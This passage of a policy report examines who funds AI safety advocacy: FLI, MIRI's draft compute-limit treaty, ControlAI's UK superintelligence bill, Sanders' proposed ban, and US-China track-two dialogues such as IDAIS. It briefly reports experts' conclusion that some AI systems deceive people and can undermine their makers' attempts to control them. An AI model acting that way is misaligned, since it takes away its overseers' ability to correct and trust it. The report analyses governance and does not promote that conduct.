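Tegmark told reporters that he sympathized with the heads of AI companies, whom he saw as stuck in a "race to the bottom". He wanted to stigmatize the race until the American government stepped in. At the time, the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI development.

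FLI's coalition broadened further in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign for a halt. Most of these groups have no particular expertise on China. Teachers and actors have reasons to fear AI that are unrelated to China, and the coalition may be harder to persuade that winning a race is worth the harm.

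The United Nations General Assembly discussed AI in September 2026. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General asked for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for cooperation and common standards for testing models.

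Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to go further immediately. He called for companies to be licensed before they develop a system and again before they release it. Companies would be liable for damage, and executives could face criminal charges if their systems caused significant harm. He also wanted to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and said countries should bar companies from their markets if they couldn't meet basic safety requirements.

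The last demand doesn't depend on Washington, because American companies would have a commercial reason to change if enough large economies barred unsafe products. But a company can earn a great deal in the United States alone, and exclusion from foreign markets would do little to stop a military project.

Aguirre blamed Silicon Valley for the race and did not mention China. This fits Tegmark's view that nationality is irrelevant, but it does little to persuade an American official who worries that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped.

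Around the same time, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The other sponsors included six governments, the Red Cross and the Elders, a group FLI had funded in 2024.

### Buterin's dissent

Buterin published his criticisms on March 13, 2026, the same month as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He wrote that FLI had originally shown him a broad plan to reduce biological, nuclear and AI risks, promote peace and help people find out what is true. In his view, FLI had since turned to cultural and political campaigns that differed from the plan he had agreed to support.

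FLI's grants partly support his account. The change was gradual and incomplete, since FLI had funded advocacy on European AI law almost as soon as his money arrived and was still paying for research on nuclear war in 2024. But it spent six times as much on marketing and communications in 2025 as in 2023, and its main campaigns were about AI.

CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reported Buterin's fear that large political campaigns could lead to authoritarian results or a global backlash. In biology, for example, he described FLI's approach as putting safeguards in AI models and in the machines that make DNA so that they refuse to produce anything dangerous. He called this fragile because people can get around the safeguards. He thought that when they fail, governments may ban AI models that anyone can download and modify, and that the next step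 would be to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world and stop everyone else from catching up. He warned that policies like this "make the rest of the world your enemy".

FLI has opposed that last step. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argued against a plan for one side to get ahead and stay ahead. Buterin's warning about a trusted company applies at least as well to Amodei's coalition as to anything FLI has proposed. However, Tegmark did want the United States and China to end up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into accepting their standards, which other governments might resent as much as enforcement by one country.

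Buterin's worry about concentrated power also applies to licensing. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon that licenses and limits on open models could protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. Cumming denied that FLI was pushing for rules that would help companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said its efforts were modest compared with what the technology industry spends to fight regulation. The point about spending is fair, but a rule can favor large companies even if they opposed it.

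Safety laws may also exempt the state. FLI's lobbyists helped get rules on the most general AI models into the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. An American law with a similar exemption would restrain companies but leave the Pentagon free to continue the race that FLI wants to stop.

Buterin still praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration as a "very good philosophical path forward" because it was meant to keep people in charge and prevent AI from concentrating power. FLI has not retreated from the policies that worried him, and in September Aguirre called for requiring licenses even before AI development begins. Buterin had given the coins without conditions, so he could not stop FLI from spending the money.

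## Who pays for campaigns to halt frontier AI by treaty

FLI also gives money to people who want frontier AI development to stop. Holly Elmore's PauseAI US, the American counterpart of the international protest group PauseAI, campaigns for a treaty to pause development. ControlAI, a London organization, drafts laws against superintelligence and urges politicians to pass them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, worked for most of its history on the mathematics of controlling AI. Its leaders came to think nobody would solve the problem in time, and MIRI now mainly argues for an international ban.

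### The known donors

| Recipient | Donor | Date | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | 2020 | $7.7 million | General support |
| MIRI | Anonymous | 2021 | about $15.6 million | Cryptocurrency |
| MIRI | Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | about $4.4 million | Cryptocurrency |
| MIRI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $1,607,000 | Mostly a matching pledge |
| PauseAI US | Survival and Flourishing Fund | By 2024 | – | Several small early grants |
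| PauseAI US | FLI | Listed May 2026 | $200,000 | Public awareness |
| ControlAI | Undisclosed | – | – | – |

MIRI received its largest gifts while it was still mainly a research institute, so they are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy or Buterin wanted a treaty. Gifts of known size since then total about $1.8 million, less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET.

PauseAI US nearly ran out of money in 2024. Elmore (2024) wrote in a public appeal that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given her organization several early grants but, to her surprise, nothing in its main round. The organization had enough money to last until the end of that year. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a later grant from the institute (FLI), which supports the message that nobody should build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe. Most of FLI's money comes from cryptocurrency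 that Buterin donated, so he has probably helped pay for this campaign, whatever he now thinks of FLI's politics.

PauseAI, the international group, has had support from Lightspeed Grants, a program that Tallinn helped fund in 2023. Some of PauseAI's donors are individuals who think peaceful protests work.

ControlAI's donors are unknown. Its *About Us* lists staff but no funders, and American law generally lets a 501(c)(4) organization keep its donors' names private. Longterm Wiki, which is not always reliable, reports that ControlAI was trying to raise £1 million around the start of 2026 and had disclosed no major funders. Politicians who adopt ControlAI's draft bills therefore can't check whether its donors have a stake in the outcome.

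### How Tallinn's fund came to support MIRI

An organization applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first asks for a "speculation grant", a quick payment that one of Tallinn's trusted "speculators" can approve. The grant guarantees that the fund's evaluators, called recommenders, will consider the application in the next round. The fund says that over 95% of the applications recommenders considered in past rounds had a speculation grant. PauseAI US passed this first stage more than once.

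The main round favors applicants that one evaluator rates very highly over applicants that every evaluator rates fairly well. Suppose Tallinn trusts two evaluators equally and lets each direct $1 million. If one thinks a halt campaign is the best use of every dollar and the other thinks it is useless, the campaign gets $1 million. If they had averaged their estimates first, all $2 million might have gone to an organization that both considered fairly good.

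In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve human evaluators and a simulated one whose opinions were the average of theirs. The fund reports that the simulated evaluator recommended nothing for MIRI. Almost all of MIRI's recommended funding came from the Freedom Track, a panel of three who looked especially for work against concentrations of power. The Main Track recommended little, but two of its six evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and presumably could not recommend money for it.

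The Freedom Track evaluators were Nell Watson, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and someone who chose to remain anonymous. The published figures don't show which of them favored MIRI. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Such rules probably help a famous institute more than a new protest group.

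MIRI had already received $215,000 as a speculation grant, and the other $1,392,000 was a matching pledge. The fund's software favored applicants who accepted such pledges, so the recommended total is more than Tallinn was willing to pay unconditionally.

Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI appears in the 2025 list, but Tallinn may have given either group money that the list does not show. The list covers most but not all of the fund's recommendations, and in 2024 the fund also set up a committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

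### Why larger grantmakers stayed away

When Open Philanthropy funded CSET in 2019, it worried that heavy regulation of AI might be premature. By October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, had partly moved away from that view. Speaking only for himself, he said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but he was unsure about a partial pause. In the payoff example, a country that holds back alone gets the worst result.

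The law is another obstacle, because Good Ventures cannot earmark grants for lobbying, a large part of ControlAI's work. But Moskovitz and Tuna could give personally, and Good Ventures could pay for research on how to verify a treaty, so the law only partly explains why these funders keep their distance from treaty campaigns. A grantmaker that has spent more than $140 million on think tanks with access to the Pentagon and the White House may also fear losing that access if it funds protesters, though this is a guess.

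Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, opposes starting with something milder. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, he argued that slowing down would not reduce the danger, because a slower race still ends with a machine nobody can control. He also thinks governments can't wait for clearer evidence. In a June essay for the online magazine Persuasion, he warned that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make it impossible within a few years to monitor who is building superintelligence. If he is right, a grantmaker that waits until a global pause is politically realistic may find that the pause can no longer be enforced.

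### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limit would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers would have to report training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. People could keep using existing AI systems, but no company could train a new one as large as those it already sells.

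Inspectors can't measure FLOP from outside a building, so the treaty depends on counting chips. Governments would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it to a site that inspectors could monitor. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories to count new chips, and could demand to visit suspicious sites. The treaty would also ban certain research, because a much more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model under the FLOP limit.

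The exemption for small clusters allows only slow training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would take a month. Inspectors can therefore ignore a university laboratory with a dozen chips but must notice if a thousand go missing.

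A country that refused to join the treaty would first face trade restrictions and other economic pressure. If it still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Schmidt and his co-authors expected rival governments to threaten such attacks even without a treaty. MIRI wants governments to agree beforehand on what would justify an attack, which might reduce the risk that a country attacks an ordinary commercial project by mistake.

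### ControlAI's bill

ControlAI has concentrated on national laws that would lead to a treaty. Its published draft for the British Parliament, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state and sets no limit on computing power. The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it was able to neutralize, subvert or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

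Nobody can safely test for that power by letting a system try to use it, so ControlAI also wants to restrict the steps that lead there. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much and for what purpose. All suppliers would have to report suspicious customers to the Home Secretary, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills in systems that act without real human direction:

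- breaking into computer networks
- manipulating people into doing harm
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing weapons and other dangerous technology

Automating AI research, the "recursive self-improvement" that Aguirre wants to halt, would be a crime in itself. Anyone who developed superintelligence, on purpose or recklessly, could go to prison for life, and a court could fine a company 10% of its worldwide turnover. Inspectors could enter business premises, operate an AI system themselves and forbid its owner to watch. The Home Secretary could also stop a company's work for six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

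Miotti has shown congressional offices an American draft that, he says, would ban superintelligence but let other AI development for defense and competitiveness continue. Judging by the British draft, the range of permitted development could be narrow. The British prohibitions bind the Crown (the British state), so a military laboratory could be committing a crime if it trained a system to break into enemy networks autonomously. General-purpose models also tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, and ControlAI would require developers to manage skills that carry over in this way. Companies could keep selling medical software and chatbots, but improving the most capable models would be legally risky.

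The rule on automated research applies only if no person specified or approved the goals and methods before each important stage, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the AI system proposed. For the four skills, ControlAI disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it didn't use those words for research.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a broader ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that some current models qualify. Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the ban could get up to 20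 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

### What about China?

MIRI answers that China would help to lead the treaty. Like Tegmark, MIRI thinks Chinese leaders have as much reason as American ones to fear an AI that would overpower their government. The treaty can't begin until both governments believe this, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

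ControlAI would start without waiting for China. Miotti wants the United States and its allies to ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries one at a time, and deter anyone who refuses. He expects the West's control of the chip supply to provide much of the leverage needed. His essay for Persuasion listed export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as possible responses to a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway. The British draft also emphasizes allies. It would require the government to pursue a worldwide ban and talk to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It leaves the minister to decide which other governments to approach, and doesn't mention China.

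A campaign against the AI race relies on some of the tools that Americans built to win it, most clearly export controls, which Sanders and Casar would also use. But restricting chips also gives China a reason to make its own, in factories that no foreign inspector visits, and each year of success would weaken the leverage Miotti is counting on. An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez offers a better incentive. It would restrict advanced chips only for countries that lack laws to protect people from AI, so China could in principle regain access by passing such laws.

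Miotti's "credible deterrence" also needs to be more specific. Sanctions may discourage a government that wants superintelligence for commercial reasons, but they are unlikely to stop one that expects to dominate the world within a year or two. MIRI is more open about what the members would do if sanctions failed. ControlAI's British draft requires plans for responding to a superintelligence project abroad, involving the armed forces and intelligence services, but it doesn't authorize an attack on one.

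### Could inspectors catch a secret project?

Even a government that wanted a ban would hesitate to sign if its rival could cheat undetected. Miotti replies that building frontier AI is a huge industrial process with few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML and designs mostly from Nvidia. The largest data centers use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025, so a government with spy satellites should be able to find others like it.

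Smaller sites are harder to find. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in less than ten months. They would need roughly 14 megawatts, which a large factory might use, and a satellite image of the building might show nothing unusual. If a country owned ten million such chips, inspectors could account for 99.9% of them and still miss the 10,000 needed for this project. Satellites are therefore useful mainly for finding the biggest projects, and a treaty would need sales records, factory monitoring and visits to catch the rest.

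The worst problem is probably the chips that companies sold before anyone kept a reliable count. Tallinn's fund has supported hardware-enabled guarantees, but these would work only on new chips, and a government making its own chips could leave the guarantees out.

Progress in algorithms would gradually undermine even a perfect count. Suppose the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then fit under MIRI's limit in a little over four years. This is why MIRI wants to ban some research as well as large training runs. The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a few people with a good idea are much harder to find than a data center.

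Inspectors could probably detect a very large project today, but a smaller one only if governments had tracked their chips carefully for years. As in the payoff example, whether that is enough depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. ControlAI and MIRI think a country that cheated successfully would destroy itself too, but even a government that agreed with them would need to know that its rival also agreed.

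### The bills and campaigns by late 2026

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. His version may differ in detail from the published draft. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like his very rarely become law, mostly because Parliament gives them so little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that legislators often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel said his bill was partly meant to make the government confront the threat, and he wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

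ControlAI had been building support for months. In January, the House of Lords debated superintelligence, and a co-chair of Parliament's all-party group on AI said he was still optimistic about the technology but increasingly alarmed about its direction, particularly in defense (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). By July, politicians in London increasingly wanted the government to formally recognize AI as a security threat, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

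More than 125 parliamentarians have joined a ControlAI coalition that calls superintelligence a security threat and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Fewer have endorsed a ban. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, over 70 publicly asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt ControlAI's bill, according to Miotti. That is about 5% of the two houses combined, a respectable share for such a drastic proposal.

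ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another, more modest proposal from Sobel, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down British data centers in an AI emergency. Just over ten members of Parliament supported it. Because the government wants to pass the bill, ministers would have to accept or reject the amendment, whereas they can let Sobel's own bill run out of time.

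The American ban is at an earlier stage. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for outlawing superintelligence. In its September 3 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office called the bill "forthcoming", so he and Casar had not yet introduced it. Sanders is an independent and Casar a Democrat, and they would need Republican votes to pass it. ControlAI has shown its own draft to offices in both parties, but Miotti did not name any member of Congress who had agreed to sponsor it.

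## Funding for dialogue with China and for international AI governance bodies

A treaty on superintelligence would need China's signature, so someone has to find out what Chinese scientists and officials might accept. A few funders pay for track-two dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet unofficially to inform their governments. Others support organizations that work through the United Nations and similar bodies, where the United States and China are two members among many.

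### The organizations and their donors

The best-known talks on frontier AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. The nonprofit that runs the series, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project of the safety research group FAR.AI, which announced the forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

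Two funders have published grants to the forum: Open Philanthropy (*Safe AI Forum operating expenses*) and the Packard Foundation (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). The table also lists FLI's gifts to two organizations that work mostly with governments and international bodies.

| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy | By 2025 | $1,167,513 | AI policy work (two grants) |
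| Safe AI Forum | Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS, one year |
| Safe AI Forum | Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS, one year |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | FLI | 2024 | $1,500,000 | General support |
| The Future Society | FLI | Probably 2021 | $120,000 | Advocacy on the EU's AI Act |

The forum's known grants total about $1.6 million, which would have funded CSET for less than two months at the rate of its first grant. Meeting hosts may also cover some of the costs. Packard's 2026 grant came from its program on democracy, rights and governance, so dialogue with China evidently appeals to some foundations outside the small group of AI safety donors.

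Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the main Chinese organization devoted to AI safety. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile of its founder, describes it as a social enterprise. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. Judging by the headlines of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia tests frontier models, writes an annual report on AI safety in China and runs a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

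It is unclear who pays for Concordia's work. Social enterprises usually sell services, so some of the money may come from clients. Tse is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that has received Open Philanthropy money, but that affiliation, paid or not, would not make Concordia a grantee.

More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who co-founded the policy nonprofit The Future Society, also started AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings for governments, companies, researchers and investors. FLI's Anthony Aguirre gave a keynote at the second meeting, as Communications of the ACM reported. Neither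 of FLI's two gifts was specifically for work on China.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works with diplomats and UN staff on frontier AI. Organizations like it have to work with governments whose priorities differ from their own. Six months of consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser to the dialogue, who talked about adoption and economic growth.

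Governments as well as donors can sponsor scientific exchanges, and Singapore's organized one in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Huawei and two Chinese universities. One of them, Pan Xudong of Fudan University, had signed an IDAIS statement the year before. A government can invite other governments more easily than a nonprofit can, and Singapore does not need a new grant every year. But it also has to protect its relations with Washington and Beijing, which may limit what it puts on the agenda.

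### From invitation to signed statement

The organizers of a track-two dialogue first find a partner in the host country and choose a small group of people who are respected in their own countries. IDAIS invites senior computer scientists, governance experts, a few company researchers and some former officials. They speak for themselves, so their governments can consider the result without having to defend it. After a day or more of private discussion, they agree on a text that everyone present is willing to sign, which tends to leave out the most divisive subjects. The organizers then publish the statement in English and Chinese with the signatories' names, and the participants present it to officials.

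The Safe AI Forum held the fourth dialogue in Shanghai from July 22 to 25, 2025, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, took part. Geoffrey Hinton and Russell attended from the West. The governance experts included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Fu Ying, the former deputy foreign minister who had met Schmidt in 2019. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the organizers' account of the meeting.

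The participants discussed deception by AI systems and concluded that some systems could already undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and sometimes tended to do so. They wanted governments to require safety tests before release, and monitoring before and after it. They also called for "global verifiable red lines", actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and for research on systems that are safe by design. IDAIS's summary of the statement does not mention export controls or military AI.

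The 32 signatories included Max Tegmark of FLI, who wants to stop the race, and Dan Hendrycks, who had written with Schmidt about deterring it by sabotage. People with very different strategies toward China can evidently support the same red lines. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun also signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba or DeepSeek did.

The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Hinton and other guests of the World AI Conference also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, on July 24, according to TMTPost, a Chinese business outlet.

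On July 26, the day after the dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. The Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, the newsletter Geopolitechs reported. A national plan takes far longer than a day to write, so the Shanghai statement is very unlikely to have been its source. An earlier dialogue might have influenced the plan, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence of that. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the meeting in Venice, applied the term to AI safety, whereas Li talked about AI itself as a public good, and his first suggestion was to make it available to everyone.

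No government is known to have adopted the Shanghai statement's wording since then. The closest any IDAIS text has come to official use is two footnotes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. The footnotes cite the statements from the first two meetings, which shows that UN staff knew about them but not that any member state acted on them.

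### Why independent money rarely reaches Chinese safety work

IDAIS depends on Chinese partners that already have the state's approval. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in October 2026 that few other partners exist because independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money".

China has 539 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion, compared with 989 worth $8.4 trillion in the United States, according to the Forbes figures that ChinaTalk used. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, while American charities received $557 billion. American billionaires have about four times as much money as Chinese ones, but American charities receive 27 times as much, so most of the gap in donations must have causes other than billionaires' wealth.

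One cause is the 2016 Charity Law, which gave charities a clearer legal status and their donors tax incentives. In return, charities had to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment to Article 4 put charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A donor can easily support a hospital or a school under these rules, but someone who wants to start an organization that criticizes AI companies, or tells the government it is moving too fast, has much less security.

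A separate law from the same year requires a foreign nonprofit that wants to work in China to register an office there or act through an approved Chinese partner. The public-security authorities oversee the system. American funders also have their own limits, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule against grants in adversarial countries. An American donor who wants to help Chinese safety researchers can therefore face obstacles in both countries.

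The scholars ChinaTalk cites mostly support its account. Angela Bies and Scott Kennedy describe a paradox in which the state wants more philanthropy and a stronger social sector but also wants to limit advocacy. Shawn Shieh, a research associate at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home in the years after the law on foreign organizations. His finding concerns nonprofits in general, not AI groups. The shares could have changed partly because Chinese giving grew, so the figures alone don't show how much foreign money the law kept out.

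The legal explanation is strongest for advocacy groups and independent research institutes. It is weaker for technical research at universities, because education received 25% of Chinese donations in 2023 and scientific research about 10%. A billionaire worried about AI could presumably endow a professorship in AI safety without offending anyone. Few seem to have done so, perhaps as much because of their interests as because of the law. Companies, which supplied 77% of donations, also have less reason than private individuals to pay for research that might slow their industry.

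ChinaTalk estimated Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year. That estimate may already be too low, given Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026, but even the lower figure is far more than independent Chinese groups appear to have.

The state pays for most of the work instead. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety program and produces roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese frontier safety research. It also develops its own models, so its safety researchers compete for money with the people who make the models more powerful. The same is broadly true of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, founded in February 2025, is a network of people who already worked elsewhere and has no budget or staff of its own.

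This system can still produce a lot of research. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year. State and university money can pay for papers, but there are few outside organizations that might press companies to publish their results.

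Companies that sell safety services supply some of the rest. A developer that wants to offer an AI product to the Chinese public must first get onto a government list, which has more than 6,000 approved entries. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that handle the application and larger firms that offer third-party testing. These firms have a steady income that doesn't depend on donors. But their customers pay mainly for what the regulator demands, so it is hard to make money from work on dangers that no regulator has noticed.

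For this reason, small sums might accomplish more in China than in California, if donors could get them there. But the money could also harm its recipients, because the Chinese authorities may see a researcher who takes American money as an agent of American policy. Paying for a meeting outside China, or for a foreign organization's half of a joint event, is safer, which is probably why so much of the published funding takes that form.

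### Would talks help China delay?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, expects Beijing to use AI talks in bad faith. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue and the greatest possible pressure through export controls. He fears that China would otherwise get a reason to ask for restraint without having to change anything itself.

He was writing about official negotiations, which can produce concessions. Scientists in a dialogue have less to concede. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held track-two talks on AI and national security since 2019, and those talks did not stop the United States from imposing the chip controls of October 2022. The talks may have softened American policy in ways nobody can see, but the chip controls are the largest test of the objection so far, and they are evidence against it.

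The Korea Times proposed that each government learn enough about what the other fears, and how it manages those dangers, that neither can still use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. This goal doesn't require good faith. The article also proposed keeping safety out of trade negotiations, because a safety measure that one side exchanges for a tariff cut can be withdrawn in the next dispute. After the two countries agreed in September 2026 to continue an official dialogue, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that McGuire himself thinks talks can help both governments understand the risks.

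Scientists can also help to work out how inspectors would catch violations of an agreement. The Venice statement asked for research on exactly this.

### Would Americans give away know-how?

Safety research and capability research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so an American who explains the method to Chinese colleagues may help a competitor. No leak of this kind from IDAIS has become public, though participants would have little reason to report one and might not recognize it.

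Much of the relevant research is already published, and the United States also gains information from dialogue. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials said official talks can show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable. Some know-how is also worth sharing with China. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would be safer if its developers learned to make it refuse more reliably. Danzig made the same argument about dangerous technology in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made a similar case for official talks, because people anywhere can misuse a model regardless of where it was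 developed.

The risk will probably grow as the talks become more useful. A statement that AI should not deceive people reveals nothing, but a joint plan to stop AI-assisted attacks may require both sides to discuss how such attacks work. The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute that Zhang founded, participants warned that within a year people with limited skills might be able to carry out some attacks that now require a state.

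### Do the participants have any power?

A company can sign a safety statement without changing what it does. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed the red lines agreed in Beijing in March 2024, which would prohibit AI that can improve or copy itself without human help. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) announced the result, and IDAIS reported that Chinese officials received it with enthusiasm. In May 2024, Zhipu and other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that more than a year later, none of the Chinese companies that made the promise had kept it, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

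The Chinese participants still have closer ties to government than the Western ones. Zhou chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards, and two of the Shanghai signatories work for a think tank under the industry ministry. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but its accounts of the first four dialogues name no serving American official. The series has been much better at reaching the Chinese government than the American one. A funder worried about American policy might get more from paying for briefings in Washington after each meeting than from adding another famous scientist to the list.

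The strongest claim for track-two influence comes from MacCarthy and Schonander, who write that talks between Brookings and Tsinghua helped lay the groundwork for the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the November 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as a result of that meeting.

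In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former member of the Biden administration gives officials more of the credit. The former official recalls that Beijing at first had no interest in the subject and disliked the export controls, but came around after American officials had pressed for a long time and Chinese leaders saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead. The accounts are compatible if the unofficial talks gave both governments people who already understood the subject, and officials then applied the pressure. On that reading, track-two dialogue can make an official agreement easier to reach once leaders want one, but it has not yet persuaded them to seek one.

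## Funders that support both security-oriented and cooperation-oriented work

Several donors fund both dialogue with China and national-security research in Washington. Open Philanthropy funded RAND and the Safe AI Forum. In a single round in 2025, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to RAND's AI center; the Simon Institute, which works with UN diplomats; and MIRI, which advocates a treaty to stop frontier AI.

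### How the money divides

The table below sorts policy organizations by their main audience. A group is Washington-centered if it mainly addresses the US executive branch and Congress, and multilateral if it mainly addresses several governments or a body such as the United Nations. Groups that mainly address another country's government, American states, companies, scholars or the public count as neither. The count leaves out technical research, forecasting, journalism and general courses. It puts all of an organization's funding in one category, whatever project the money was for.

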